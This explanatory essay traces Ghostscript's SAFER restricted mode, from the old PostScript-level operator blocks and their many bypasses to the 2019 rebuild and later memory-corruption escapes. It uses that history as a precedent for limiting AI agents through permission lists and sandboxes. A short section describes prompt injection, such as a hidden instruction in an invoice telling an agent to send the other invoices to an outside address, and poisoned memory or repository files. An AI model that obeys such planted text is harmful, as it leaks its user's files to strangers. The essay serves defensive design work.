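# PostScript's restricted mode for untrusted documents as a precedent for AI agent permissions

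## Why can a document be dangerous, and why compare it with an AI agent?

PostScript is a programming language for describing printed pages. Each PostScript document is a program, and software called an interpreter runs it to produce the page. The language can also open, overwrite and delete files, so a document from a stranger can be dangerous to run. Ghostscript, a widely used open-source interpreter maintained by the company Artifex, therefore has a restricted mode called SAFER, which limits a document's access to files and some system functions. Researchers kept finding holes in that mode, and Artifex rebuilt it in 2019. This history is a possible precedent for AI agents, which are language models that run commands and operate software on a person's behalf, often while reading text that strangers wrote.

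### A page that runs

In the 1970s each maker's printers had their own control language, and a word processor from one company worked only with that company's machines. According to the technology site Hackaday, John Warnock and Chuck Geschke, two researchers at Xerox, spent two years trying to bring a common printing language to market there, failed, and left to found Adobe. According to *PostScript* (Brock, 2022), a history for the Computer History Museum, Adobe was founded in December 1982 and released PostScript, "a complete programming language", in 1984.

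A page could also be sent to the printer as a grid of dots, but at printing resolution the grid is bulky and suits only one kind of machine. A program that draws the page is short, and each printer can run it at its own resolution, so the same file gives a good page at 300 dots per inch and a better one at 2,400. Running the program required a computer inside the printer. Apple's $7,000 LaserWriter had a more powerful computer than most of the Macs connected to it.

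Here is a complete PostScript document:

```
%!PS
/square { 40 0 rlineto 0 40 rlineto -40 0 rlineto closepath stroke } def
1 1 5 { 60 mul 100 moveto square } for
showpage
```

The opening line is a comment that marks the file as PostScript.

The line beneath it defines a new command called `square`. PostScript puts numbers before the operator (built-in command) that uses them, so `40 0 rlineto` means "add a line from here to a point 40 units to the right and 0 units up". A unit is 1/72 of an inch. Two more lines go up and back to the left, `closepath` joins the end to the start, and `stroke` draws the outline. Nothing appears on the page yet because `def` only stores these instructions under the name `square`.

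Next, a loop counts from 1 to 5, multiplies each count by 60, moves to that distance from the left edge at a height of 100 units, and runs `square` there. Finally, `showpage` outputs the finished page, with five squares in a row.

PostScript can count, multiply and store procedures, none of which is specific to printing. It also has conditions and variables, and with enough time and memory it can compute whatever any other programming language can. A Hackaday commenter recalled a university that charged by the second for the mainframe but ten cents a page for the PostScript printer, however long the page took to compute. The commenter used the printer to run all the calculations for a thesis, with mathematical libraries they had written or borrowed.

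PostScript's file operators can make a document dangerous. Writing for Artifex, Liddell (2019) explained in *Security Hardening Ghostscript* that the language has operators for reading, writing and manipulating files, and that its designers put no limits on them because attacks of this kind hardly existed at the time. Suppose someone adds a few lines to the five squares and a reader opens the document on an ordinary computer with no restrictions in force. The reader might see only the five squares, but the document could list the names of the reader's files. It could copy the text of a letter into another file or onto the page itself, which matters if a web service sends the page back to whoever uploaded the document. It could also rename, overwrite or delete files.

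Adobe's later format, PDF, removes much of the problem by dropping the programming language. A PDF file describes what the page looks like, and a basic one involves no real code execution. Brock calls the change safer and easier to use. The change was possible because people want little from a document beyond the finished page. But PostScript files remained in circulation, and software that handles PDF often handles PostScript too.

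### Whose authority the document uses

Many people who run Ghostscript have never heard of it, because other programs call it for them. Ghostscript's product page, *The #1 PDF Conversion Tool and SDK Available Today*, lists uses that include conversion on web servers, previews in document management systems, archiving and cloud printing. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, describes it as embedded in operating systems, software suites and libraries that serve both desktop programs and web servers. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Exploiting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Ghostscript* quotes researchers who say that web applications that convert or preview documents often use it "under the hood". These applications run Ghostscript on files that come from their users.

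So running a document involves at least two people, the one who wrote it and the one who opened it. An operating system gives a running program the rights of the account that started it, which here is the reader's or the web service's, regardless of who wrote the document. If the reader can delete a file, so can Ghostscript. Without further limits, the document that Ghostscript is running can delete it too, so an author with no account on the machine can use the rights of someone else's.

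People guard against this quite well when they know they are running a program. Liddell observed that computer users generally would not run a script from an unknown source, yet open PostScript and PDF files from unknown sources without hesitation. The user may not even need to open the file. The trade site TechTarget reported that the document viewer Evince installed a small tool that made preview images for file managers, and that the tool used Ghostscript for PostScript files. A web page could make the Chrome browser download a file without the user clicking anything. The CERT Coordination Center's *Ghostscript contains multiple -dSAFER sandbox bypass vulnerabilities* (2018) therefore warned that, on systems with the flaws it described, merely downloading a file from a website might let an attacker run commands with Ghostscript's privileges.

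The developers of Gnome, the desktop system that includes Evince, responded by running the preview tool in a sandbox, where other software limits what a program can reach. The tool still runs the stranger's document, but it can't reach most of the reader's computer.

### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls over many steps. A tool call is a request for software outside the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then chooses its next request.

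Suppose an office manager has a folder of forty supplier invoices and asks an agent to enter the totals in a spreadsheet and point out anything overdue. The model requests a list of the files, and the surrounding software returns forty names. The model then requests the first invoice, finds the total and the due date, asks the software to write both into the spreadsheet, and goes on to the next. The ninth invoice is in Swiss francs, so the model requests a web search for the exchange rate. The manager never mentioned exchange rates and did not know the job would involve the internet.

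Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three products of this kind that are in everyday use. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers and cannot access the files on the user's machine. Claude Code, mainly for programmers, works on the user's machine and can access files, the network and the shell, the program through which a user types commands to the operating system. Claude Cowork is for general office work and can access a folder that the user selects.

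The two basic ways to limit such an agent, a permission list and a sandbox, work together. A permission list states what a program may access, and everything else is refused. For the invoices, it might name the folder, the spreadsheet and one website with exchange rates. A sandbox can enforce the list whatever the model requests. Cowork, for example, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The folder the user chose and a settings folder appear there, but the user's other files and passwords stay outside.

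Suppose the thirtieth invoice contains an instruction, in tiny print, for any AI system that reads it to send the other invoices to an outside address. If the agent does so, it has fallen for a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The supplier who wrote the instruction has no access to the manager's folder, so the attack relies on the agent's access. Software code carries the same risk. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every check for malicious software and still load a project's doctored introductory file into the model's working text.

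Models have become fairly good at resisting such attacks. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who had a hundred attempts and could adapt them succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. The higher rate is more relevant to a company whose agents read mail from the public all day, since an attacker who fails can usually try again.

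### The comparison, and an early suggestion of it

Ghostscript, a PostScript interpreter, and an AI agent with a shell both process material from strangers using the permissions of the person or company that started them. Ghostscript can carry out any program, and the agent can run any command its environment allows. In both cases, content and instructions are hard to separate. PostScript can treat the same object as data at one moment and as part of a program the next. A language model receives a manager's request and a supplier's invoice as the same kind of text, and has to determine which parts to follow.

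The comparison has limits. A PostScript interpreter follows every valid instruction, while a model follows injected instructions only sometimes. PostScript's protection therefore has to come entirely from limits on what the instructions can reach, whereas an agent's can come partly from the model's judgement. Anthropic nonetheless holds that this judgement will never be fully effective and cannot be the only protection, so much of the protection still has to come from limits like Ghostscript's. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. A PostScript program deletes a file only if someone wrote that instruction, but an agent might do so because the user asked for something careless or because the model took a harmful step that nobody requested.

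The idea that PostScript might hold lessons for other technologies is more than thirty years old. In *MIME*, the standard known as RFC 1521, Borenstein and Freed (1993) specified how email carries attachments and labels them by type. PostScript was one of the types, and the standard included a long warning about it. In the closing remarks on security, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Security Considerations*, Borenstein and Freed asked developers to pay special attention to any mail content that can trigger actions on the recipient's machine. They added that the discussion of PostScript "may serve as a model" for thinking about other such content.

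The 1996 registration of the PostScript type at IANA, the body that keeps the internet's registers of names and numbers, repeats that discussion with small changes. According to the registration, sending PostScript to a printer is usually safe because it can do little harm there, but passing it to a general-purpose interpreter on a computer is riskier. Software that displays such documents should either disable the dangerous file operators or give them no special authority, and should treat their operations as the acts of an outside party. The checks should be entirely outside the reach of the PostScript language, with no way for a document to switch the full operators back on.

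The registration also lists other hazards. A document may change settings that persist and affect the next job. Some interpreters can load machine code directly, and many have their own extensions, which the registration does not cover because they are unknown. A program can loop forever or use up the machine's memory. The registration's only remedy for bugs in the interpreter is to fix them promptly.

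Several of these carry over to agents almost word for word. Anthropic names third-party plug-ins as a source of risk, and expects trouble from memory that persists between sessions, because an instruction planted there returns each time the agent starts. But Borenstein and Freed were writing about attachments, and they used "may" to suggest a way of thinking. Their suggestion isn't evidence that the remedies would work on software that plans its own steps.

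PostScript's restricted mode could be a poor precedent for agents because an agent may need broader access than an interpreter does, and its needs are harder to predict. To show a page, an interpreter needs the document, some fonts and somewhere to put the result, so a strict permission list barely limits the reader. An agent may need files, commands, websites and the power to send messages, and an attacker could use any of these through an injected instruction. A document's needs also change little from one page to the next, so a developer can list them before anyone opens the file. An agent's needs can change during a task. The office manager's agent needed an exchange rate at the ninth invoice, and a list that the manager had drawn up that morning would probably have left it out.

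## What did the first restricted mode switch off, and why did it fail?

Old SAFER, Ghostscript's restricted mode until the 2019 rebuild, began as a short PostScript program that ran before the document. A PostScript program can define a name, as the five-squares document did with `square`. It can also redefine existing names, including those of built-in operators. When someone started Ghostscript with the SAFER option, the interpreter's start-up file replaced the operators that could damage files, and any document that ran afterwards got the replacements.

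### What the replacements did

CERT printed these lines of the start-up file, as they stood in version 2.6.2, in a 1995 advisory. There are about ten, under a comment that gives their purpose: "disable some obvious ways to cause havoc".

The lines replaced three operators. The new `renamefile` and `deletefile` only raised an error. The new `file`, the operator that opens files, passed read requests to the original operator and raised the same error for all others. Without the SAFER option, the interpreter skipped these lines and the original operators stayed in place.

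Under these rules, a malicious version of the five-squares document could no longer delete or overwrite a letter on the reader's computer, but it could still read the letter and draw its text on the page.

The mode grew stricter over the years, and by version 9.26, from 2018, Ghostscript's manual described limits on reading as well. A document could read only files the user had named when starting Ghostscript, text that another program fed in directly, and files in the folders that held fonts and other resources, so Ghostscript now had a permission list for reading. The document could write only to the two standard channels for a program's results and error messages, and it could not start other programs. But as Liddell explained, the controls were part of the PostScript interpreter and kept their data in PostScript's own memory, alongside the document's variables.

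SAFER also had to cover device settings. A PostScript document can choose settings for the output device, such as the paper size. On an ordinary computer the page often goes to a file, and Ghostscript has a setting for that file's name. A document that could not open a file for writing might change the name and let Ghostscript write the file instead, so SAFER locked that setting.

The lock did not apply to the user, who could choose any output file name on the command line because Ghostscript processed the command line before it turned the mode on. Old SAFER distinguished the user's instructions from the document's by when they ran, giving the user's full authority to anything processed before the mode came on and restricting everything after.

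### Advice from 1991 and 1996

People were already arguing about this kind of restriction in 1991 on the mailing list for drafting the MIME email standard. In a discussion titled *trojan horses in RFC XXXX mail (tex/troff/postscript considered harmful)*, one participant complained that PostScript programs on NeXT computers, which used PostScript to draw the screen, could read existing files but not create new ones. The participant thought this went too far because it blocked reasonable uses along with dangerous ones.

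A harsher reply, signed "Ned" and almost certainly from Ned Freed, who later co-wrote the standard, called blocking writes "neither necessary nor sufficient". It was not sufficient because PostScript always produces output. A document that can read a password file can draw the file's contents on the page, and the page may go to the attacker. Fax gateways that accepted PostScript were a particular worry because they were built to send finished pages elsewhere. Ned had seen intruders use holes like this.

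Ned proposed running PostScript from unverified senders under a separate identity on the computer, used only for viewing such documents. It would have only the access that viewing requires, perhaps including its own temporary folder. The operating system would then enforce the limits, so a document could use any PostScript operator without gaining access to the reader's files. But some operating systems of the time had no such protection, and Ned remarked that people often ran PostScript interpreters on those systems.

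Five years later, the revised mail standard, RFC 2046, included a similar requirement in more general terms. Its text, which IANA's registration reproduces, lists `deletefile`, `renamefile`, `file` and `filenameforall` as dangerous operators and calls for checks "completely outside of the reach" of the language. It also says developers should stop documents from changing system and device settings, or at least protect those settings with a hard-to-guess password.

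Old SAFER met several of these requirements. It disabled renaming and deleting, locked the most dangerous device setting, and kept documents from changing the passwords. It did not meet the requirement about where the checks should be. RFC 2046 addressed the makers of mail programs, who could have put a barrier around the whole interpreter. Ghostscript's developers put their barrier inside the interpreter, where ten lines in a start-up file were enough at first.

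### What the list left out

Disabling dangerous operators one at a time works only while someone keeps the list complete. Ghostscript 2.6 added a feature that let a PostScript program exchange data with another program as if it were a file. The replacement for `file` checked whether a request was to read or to write, but not whether it was for an actual file. A document could therefore run commands on the reader's computer even with SAFER on. According to CERT, the gap appeared with the feature and lasted until version 3.22 beta.

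The repair added one condition to one line. The GNU edition of Ghostscript, then at version 2.6.2, did not include it, so its users had to edit the start-up file by hand or switch to the Aladdin Enterprises edition, which had a different licence. The edit made the interpreter fail for some users of version 2.6.0, because one operator in the new condition had a slightly different name in that version.

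The list was still incomplete twenty years later. RFC 2046 had singled out `filenameforall`, an operator that searches for files by name, because it may look harmless at first but can show a sender which files the recipient has access to. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, noted that SAFER still permitted it. A file named like an ordinary picture could use it to list a computer's users. The same discussion raised the worse possibility that an operator meant for loading library files could read files that SAFER should have protected.

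By then the mode had a list of permitted reads, which should have blocked anything nobody had anticipated. But each operator had to check the list separately, and any operator that didn't could access files the list did not permit.

### A mode that someone had to turn on

Even the best possible list of disabled operations would not have protected people who ran Ghostscript without SAFER, which was off by default for its first decades. Kirch (1995), in *Hacking a site with Postscript*, warned Linux users that ghostview, a viewer that used Ghostscript, did not turn SAFER on in version 1.4, though it did in version 1.5. A document from the web opened in version 1.4 could alter the file that controls which outsiders may log in without a password. Users of version 1.5 still had to check that their personal settings did not turn SAFER off.

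The following month, CERT advised making the mode permanent. An administrator could do this by removing the condition around the ten lines, so that the replacements always took effect and nothing could restore the original operators.

This broke several tools that converted PostScript into other formats, because they relied on the `file` operator. In an update that November, CERT relayed a patch by Joern Tellkamp that kept the restrictions on by default and added an option called UNSAFER to lift them. Someone then had to change each broken tool to start Ghostscript with that option.

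The patch got the converters working again, but UNSAFER lifted the restrictions for the entire run. A converter that needed to write only one file in one folder had to turn off every restriction, and an untrusted document passing through it could then do anything the converter could.

Ghostscript kept the mode optional for another 24 years. The manual for version 9.26 uses the SAFER option in nearly all its opening examples and says a later release will make it the default. It also warns that scripts that open files or change restricted settings will then need an explicit exemption, much as the converters did in 1995.

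### Indirect routes

A document can make Ghostscript open a file without using a file operator. It can do this through the output-file setting, or by naming a colour profile in its colour-management settings, which makes Ghostscript open the file containing that profile. Liddell recalled that the original controls covered only the file operations that a PostScript program requested explicitly. Artifex dealt with the indirect ones by limiting what documents could do with device settings, or by adding checks where they turned out to be necessary.

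Some real print jobs, and some of the printing industry's standard test files, failed or gave unexpected results with SAFER on because they legitimately used settings that it restricted. The mode therefore had both of the faults from the 1991 exchange, since it stopped people from doing reasonable things and still let attackers through.

A flaw from 2017 combined an indirect route with a programming mistake. According to Debian's *CVE-2017-8291*, the interpreter could confuse one type of value with another, and a document could exploit this through the output-file setting to run commands despite SAFER. Any large program may have a bug like this. It was so serious here because the setting gave access to running commands, and only checks inside the same interpreter were there to block it.

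### A switch the document could reach

PostScript's `save` operator records the state of the program's memory, and `restore` brings that state back. A long document can save at the top of each page and restore at the bottom, so that a font or definition from page one does not carry over to page two.

A restore could also undo SAFER's own settings. A print shop might start Ghostscript without restrictions so that it can load its own fonts and settings, then save that state, turn SAFER on and run a customer's document. Restoring the saved state afterwards removes the restrictions and leaves Ghostscript ready for the next job. The manual for Ghostscript 9.26 describes this way of working and adds that a crafted document might perform the restore itself. The rest of the document would then run with the user's full authority.

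On 21 August 2018, Ormandy published a series of ways to escape from SAFER. *Ghostscript SAFER Sandbox Breakout (CVE-2020-15900)*, by the security company CyberCX, reports that saving and restoring were central to them. The CERT Coordination Center issued a note the same day and eventually listed eleven affected suppliers, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and the storage company Synology. Because code that exploited the flaws was already public and so many programs call Ghostscript, the center said the most effective protection was to remove Ghostscript until a fixed version came out.

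Three days later Artifex announced that it had fixed every reported problem, and listed a dozen patches. It released version 9.24 on 3 September, and the next day Ormandy showed that a test document could still run a command in that version. Artifex fixed the flaw, but on 5 September Ormandy found a way around the fix. Ormandy (2018), in *More Ghostscript Issues*, called Ghostscript "very capable and mature software" but judged SAFER "a fragile security boundary".

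In October Ormandy described another escape, this time past a protection called execute-only. Much of Ghostscript is written in PostScript, and some of its internal procedures use powerful operators that a document must not have access to. Marking these procedures execute-only lets a document run them but not look inside. Without the marking, a document could read a procedure as data, take out a powerful operator and use it for something else.

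Ormandy was by then advising people to treat PostScript from strangers like a script downloaded from the internet, and to move to other formats where possible. Friesenhahn (2018), in *ghostscript*, objected that printing and format conversion still depended on PostScript, and asked how software was supposed to determine where a file had come from. The objection has force, because a program that converts uploads usually receives only the file. Version 9.26 was vulnerable too. TechTarget reported that Ormandy had published a working exploit for it, and that users had to apply a patch by hand because no fixed version was available yet.

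Several flaws revealed in 2019 again involved privileged internal procedures. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-14869* describes one procedure that did not properly protect the privileged operations it used. A crafted document could use this flaw to open files outside the permitted folders or run commands. The flaw affected every 9.x version before 9.50. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to act on their behalf. Here the deputy was part of Ghostscript, and it used the same memory and language as the document.

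Each patch fixed one vulnerability but left the checks where documents could access them. Liddell traced the problem to an early decision about Ghostscript's core architecture that made it "almost impossible to completely secure" the file controls. Artifex therefore moved the controls out of PostScript in the 2019 rebuild.

### How much damage the flaws allowed

In *PostScript Undead*, Müller, Mladenov and colleagues (2018) analysed Ghostscript and tested whether malicious PostScript could harm web applications. They found that 56% of the applications were vulnerable to at least one attack, as were three of the fifteen most popular websites in the Alexa ranking. The services they showed to be vulnerable include Wikipedia, Microsoft OneDrive and Google Mail.

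The 56% figure is weaker evidence about SAFER than it seems, because it covers several kinds of attack. In their conference slides, Müller and colleagues distinguish between sites where they could run commands because SAFER was off and sites where they had to bypass it. They needed no flaw to run commands on the first group, because Ghostscript without SAFER lets documents do so by design. Other attacks read or listed files, which SAFER restricted only partly, with the limits varying by version.

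Some attacks used only ordinary features of the language, including the endless loops and heavy memory use that RFC 2046 had warned about. A document can also fill the disk or print details of its environment, such as the name of the account it runs under. RFC 2046 had called for limits on running time and resource use, but the manual's description of SAFER includes none. A site might therefore count towards the 56% because a restriction was broken, missing, or not turned on.

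Müller and colleagues also showed how a site could run PostScript without its developers' knowledge. Suppose a developer writes one instruction to resize a picture with ImageMagick, a widely used collection of image tools. ImageMagick detects the file's type automatically and starts Ghostscript if the file contains PostScript. A developer who only wants to resize a picture has no reason to look up Ghostscript's options, which is a good argument for having the restrictions on by default.

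The researchers recommended that sites not run PostScript if they did not need it, and that they add another sandbox if they did. Ned had proposed something close to that sandbox 27 years earlier.

Writing for Artifex in October 2019, Liddell called some of the publicity "sensationalized" and said nobody had ever proved that an exploit could hijack a user's system. But there had been several real cases of "data leaking", which the company took extremely seriously.

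Part of this complaint is fair. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2018-023* (2018) warned that an attacker could "completely take over" a computer, while the CERT Coordination Center had said only that an attacker could run commands with Ghostscript's privileges. Those commands can do little if an administrator runs Ghostscript under an account with few rights, but on a personal computer they can normally reach all of the user's files.

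The claim that nobody had proved a hijacking is harder to accept. Ormandy's demonstrations in 2018 ran commands, which is more serious than leaking data. Attackers had also done this outside the laboratory. According to Debian's record of the 2017 flaw, they were exploiting it in April of that year. OSV's *CVE-2017-8291* (2017), an entry in a public database of software flaws, links to the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Liddell may have meant control of an entire machine, but most users would call it a hijacking if a stranger's document ran commands under their account.

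## What changed when the checks moved out of the language, and has that held?

Artifex released the rebuilt mode, new SAFER, in Ghostscript 9.50 in 2019. Old SAFER made its checks inside the PostScript interpreter, where the document's own code also ran. New SAFER makes them at the point where Ghostscript requests a file from the operating system.

### One check for every file

Ghostscript has interpreters for PostScript, PDF and some other printing languages. Each one works out what a document's instructions mean, and a shared core draws the shapes, manages colours and memory, and deals with the operating system. Liddell explained that Artifex wanted to remove the weakness in SAFER without a major rewrite of the PostScript interpreter. File requests already reached the core, so the engineers put the new checks there and wrote them in C.

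Suppose the document with the five squares also tries to read a letter on the reader's computer. The interpreter runs the `file` operator and passes the letter's name to the core. The core checks the name against a permission list and opens the file only if the list allows it. If the document instead tries to change the output-file setting or names a colour profile, the request reaches the core by a different route but goes through the same check. Under old SAFER, each route needed its own protection.

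The single check also allowed Artifex to lift old SAFER's limits on device settings, which had made some genuine print jobs fail.

The permission lists also moved, to memory that PostScript instructions cannot read or change once the mode is active. RFC 2046 had called for checks outside the reach of the language, and new SAFER comes close to that. It is still weaker than the separate identity Ned proposed in 1991, which the operating system would have enforced, because new SAFER's checks run inside Ghostscript, in the same process as the code that reads untrusted fonts and images.

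### What the lists permit

*Using*, the Ghostscript manual's chapter on running the program, describes three lists of files: those Ghostscript may read, those it may write, and those it may "control", which means rename or delete.

Suppose a print shop runs a customer's newsletter, which loads its pictures from the directory `/jobs/in`. The shop starts Ghostscript from `/jobs` and adds one option:

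```
--permit-file-read=/jobs/in/
```

The documented rules then give these results:

| What the newsletter tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/jobs/in/logo.eps` | Allowed | The file is directly inside the listed directory |
| Read `/jobs/in/old/logo.eps` | Refused | The entry does not cover subdirectories |
| Read `in/logo.eps`, a shorter name for the file in the first row | Refused | The name does not match the entry |
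| Overwrite `/jobs/in/logo.eps` | Refused | The directory is not on the write list |
| Delete `/jobs/in/logo.eps` | Refused | The directory is not on the control list |

Ghostscript refuses the read in the third row, even though the newsletter may read the same file under its full name, because it compares the text of the name with the text of the entry and does not work out whether two names lead to the same file. The comparison is case-sensitive even on Windows, where old SAFER ignored case. According to the manual, more elaborate matching would slow Ghostscript down considerably.

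The shop can avoid most of these problems by writing its entries differently. Ending the entry with `/*` would also cover the subdirectory, and a newsletter that uses short names needs an entry with short names. A slightly wrong entry usually causes a missing picture. The dangerous case is a name that passes the check but that the operating system resolves to some other file.

Ghostscript extends the shop's list with the font directories that the user names on the command line and the places where it finds fonts at startup. Few users would want to enter these locations by hand.

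### On by default, with no way back

Before the mode becomes active, PostScript code can add entries to the lists or remove them, so a print shop can run its own setup first. After activation, the code can do neither, and if a document tries to add an entry, the interpreter shuts down at once.

No instruction can turn the mode off once it is on. Restoring a saved state, which could undo old SAFER, has no effect on the new file checks. They stay in force until Ghostscript exits, so a print shop that wants to run an unrestricted job after a restricted one has to restart the program. Ghostscript's developers judged this a small loss because so few people had lifted the mode partway through a run.

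The mode is also on by default, as CERT had advised in 1995. Whoever starts Ghostscript can turn it off with the option `-dNOSAFER`, but a document cannot. With that option, documents can read, write, rename or delete any file that the operating system's permissions do not protect, unless the user activates the mode before running them.

A strict default can push people towards an option that removes every protection, such as UNSAFER in 1995. Artifex faced a milder version of this problem because SAFER disabled some operators for transparent graphics that Artifex considered risky. Once SAFER was the default, anyone who needed them would have had to give up the file checks too. Version 9.52 therefore added an option that enables only those operators, according to the release notes in Ghostscript's *News* (2026).

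### What the checks do not cover

The core can check only the requests that pass through it. Artifex reviewed its own code and the outside contributions it ships to make sure they open files through the core. But Ghostscript also uses libraries that other people maintain, and the manual warns that its developers have no control over third-party code. If such a library opens a file directly, SAFER does not check the request.

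Calling outside code can also cause other problems. In version 10.03.0, released in March 2024, Artifex addressed a flaw in how Ghostscript called Tesseract, a library that recognises text in images. Ghostscript's *News* (2024) warned that the flaw could let an attacker run code of their choice, and urged anyone who had built Ghostscript with text recognition to update quickly.

Like the old mode, new SAFER does not limit time or memory. The manual describes it as a set of controls on files. If someone changed the loop in the five-squares document so that it never ended, SAFER would let it run, because drawing squares doesn't require access to any files. *PostScript Language*, the chapter on Ghostscript's implementation of the language, lists the limit on a document's memory as "none (capacity of memory)", whereas Adobe's interpreters had a fixed limit. A web service that converts strangers'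 documents still has to set its own limits, for instance by having the operating system stop any conversion after a minute.

### What the freed settings exposed

Ghostscript comes with many output devices, which are pieces of code that each turn a finished page into a particular format, such as a PNG image or the commands for one make of printer. Once device settings were unrestricted again, a document could switch from the user's chosen device to another.

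In 2024 the security company Codean Labs described a flaw in one of these devices. OSV's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-29510* (2024), classes it as memory corruption that lets a document bypass SAFER. Codean Labs used it to run commands, and SecurityWeek reported that attackers were exploiting it too.

According to Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29510* (2024), the flaw affected versions 9.50 to 10.03.0, so it began with the redesign. Most likely, the old limits on device settings had kept documents away from the faulty code. Artifex introduced those limits to protect files, but they also reduced the amount of code that an untrusted document could reach.

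Version 10.03.1 fixed the flaw and removed several operators that Adobe's language does not include. One gave documents low-level access to the graphics library in a way that Artifex called "essentially impossible to secure", and five others handled devices. Artifex also marked nearly all of Ghostscript's internal procedures execute-only, which stops documents from looking inside them. Many had previously lacked that protection.

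These changes should not affect ordinary documents, which don't need Ghostscript's internals. Some tools used them for legitimate reasons, and Artifex warned that these tools might stop working. It offered to help their developers find an alternative, or to restore a removed operator if there was none.

In version 10.04.0, Artifex added a permission list for the devices themselves. By default, a document can now use only the device the user named on the command line and one that discards its output. The user can permit other devices by name, or all of them with an asterisk.

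New SAFER blocked access to any file not on its lists, but operators and devices stayed available until Artifex found a reason to remove or restrict them. Version 10.04.0 applied the stricter rule to devices as well, but operators are still available by default.

### Names that lead somewhere else

Some flaws since 2019 concern the check itself or the file names passed to it. Mondoo's *CVE-2021-3781* describes one that let a crafted document run commands, and rates its severity 9.9 out of 10. The flaw was in the handling of pipes, which exchange data with other programs and had already let documents escape old SAFER in the 1990s. Moving the check to the core had not made pipes safer to offer, because a mistake in handling them still let a document run commands.

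Two flaws from 2024 involved file paths. GCVE's *CVE-2024-46953* (2024) describes a number that could grow too large while Ghostscript was processing the name of the output file. This could cut the path short and might allow a document to reach other files or run code. OSV's *CVE-2024-46954* describes an error in decoding the characters of a file name, which might let a path lead out of its directory. Artifex fixed both in version 10.04.0, but the decoding fix was incomplete. Artifex completed it in 10.05.0, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-46646*.

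Errors in interpreting file names are difficult to rule out as long as Ghostscript checks names. Suppose a print shop's list of permitted paths has an entry for `/jobs/in/`, but a decoding error makes the checker and the operating system read the same name differently. The checker could approve a picture in that directory while the operating system opened a letter somewhere else, exposing the letter even though the shop's entry was correct.

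A flaw in the Windows edition involved where Ghostscript looks for its own files. Security NEXT's *PDF処理ソフト「Ghostscript」の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a report on a Japanese security news site, explains that a local user could plant a file where Ghostscript searches for PostScript resources. When another user or a service started Ghostscript, the planted code could run with the rights of that user or service. Ghostscript was again a confused deputy, although the attacker needed an account on the machine and could not simply send a document. Artifex fixed the flaw in version 10.08.0.

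The lists could also allow too much even when the code had no errors. The security company RedTeam Pentesting printed the default entries for version 10.00.0 and found that documents could read and write everything in the computer's temporary directory, which it called "not really documented". Many programs leave files there while they work. A website might put each customer's upload in the temporary directory before converting it, and one customer's document could then read or overwrite another's.

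Artifex removed the temporary directory from the default lists in version 10.07.1, on 19 May 2026, along with the operator that let documents create temporary files. Ghostscript can still use the directory for its own work. For more than six years after the redesign, the new checks had allowed documents access that most of them did not need.

### Memory errors underneath the checks

PostScript does not let a document choose a place in the computer's memory and write there. Ghostscript's core is written in C, which allows this and relies on programmers to avoid mistakes. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program might reserve room for a hundred numbers and then write a hundred and one. The extra number overwrites whatever is next in memory, and someone who controls that number may be able to change how the program behaves.

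Memory errors matter a great deal for new SAFER because its permission lists are also stored in Ghostscript's memory. PostScript instructions cannot change these lists after activation, but a document that exploits a memory error is no longer limited to PostScript instructions.

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found six memory flaws in Ghostscript, all buffer overflows. The security research firm Trail of Bits confirmed them and rated them as high severity. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, Trail of Bits sent them to Artifex on 5 April, a patch came out on 21 May, and Anthropic made the flaws public on 17 August. Ghostscript 10.08.0, released on 8 September, fixed another buffer overflow, in the code that processes JPEG 2000 images. Security NEXT gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

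The same release fixed the most serious failure of new SAFER so far. The security company pwn.ai had found that a crafted document could switch off SAFER's checks by exploiting a use-after-free in font loading, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Artifex had built the mode so that nothing could deactivate it, but that was true only while Ghostscript's memory was intact.

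According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026), pwn.ai ran commands on servers through about ten common applications, some of which required no login. With the webmail program Roundcube, the recipient only had to open a message with a crafted attachment. Each time, the commands ran under the account that processes documents, which normally has few rights. Nobody has reported a real attack.

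Ken Sharp, the Artifex developer who handled the fix, described the code as "well known to be a vulnerability, but difficult to eradicate". KBY Technologies' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396* (2026), which draws on an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, traces the flaw to an internal PostScript procedure that used a privileged operator without properly checking its input. Several of the flaws from 2018 and 2019 had also involved privileged procedures. The redesign had moved the file checks out of PostScript, but much of Ghostscript's own code was still written in it.

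In one of pwn.ai's tests, a crafted document got past SAFER, but the operating system's restrictions on Ghostscript blocked the command. The test used the document route in Plesk, a control panel for web servers. This was a single test, and pwn.ai did not try it on a live installation. The result is still unsurprising, because corrupting Ghostscript's memory does not change rules that the operating system enforces. The makers of AI agents rely on sandboxes for the same reason.

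A fix also takes time to reach users. *Upload2Shell* (2026), pwn.ai's own account, dates the discovery to 27 July and the report to Artifex to 2 September at the latest. Artifex released its fix within about a week of that September date. Debian's current fixed build for its stable edition followed on 10 October, and Ubuntu's fixed packages on 21 October. Google closed the route through its own document processing on 10 November.

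Some copies may go unpatched for much longer, because applications often include their own copy of Ghostscript, and updating the operating system does not update that copy. The Plesk installation in pwn.ai's test had version 9.54.0, which included new SAFER but none of the restrictions that Artifex added from 10.03.1 onwards.

### What a count of flaws can show

Ghostscript version 10.05.0, released in March 2025, fixed eight flaws with CVE numbers and a ninth that was still waiting for one, according to Ghostscript's *News* (2025). But the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look, and they have been looking much harder, so the number of recent flaws doesn't by itself show that the redesign failed.

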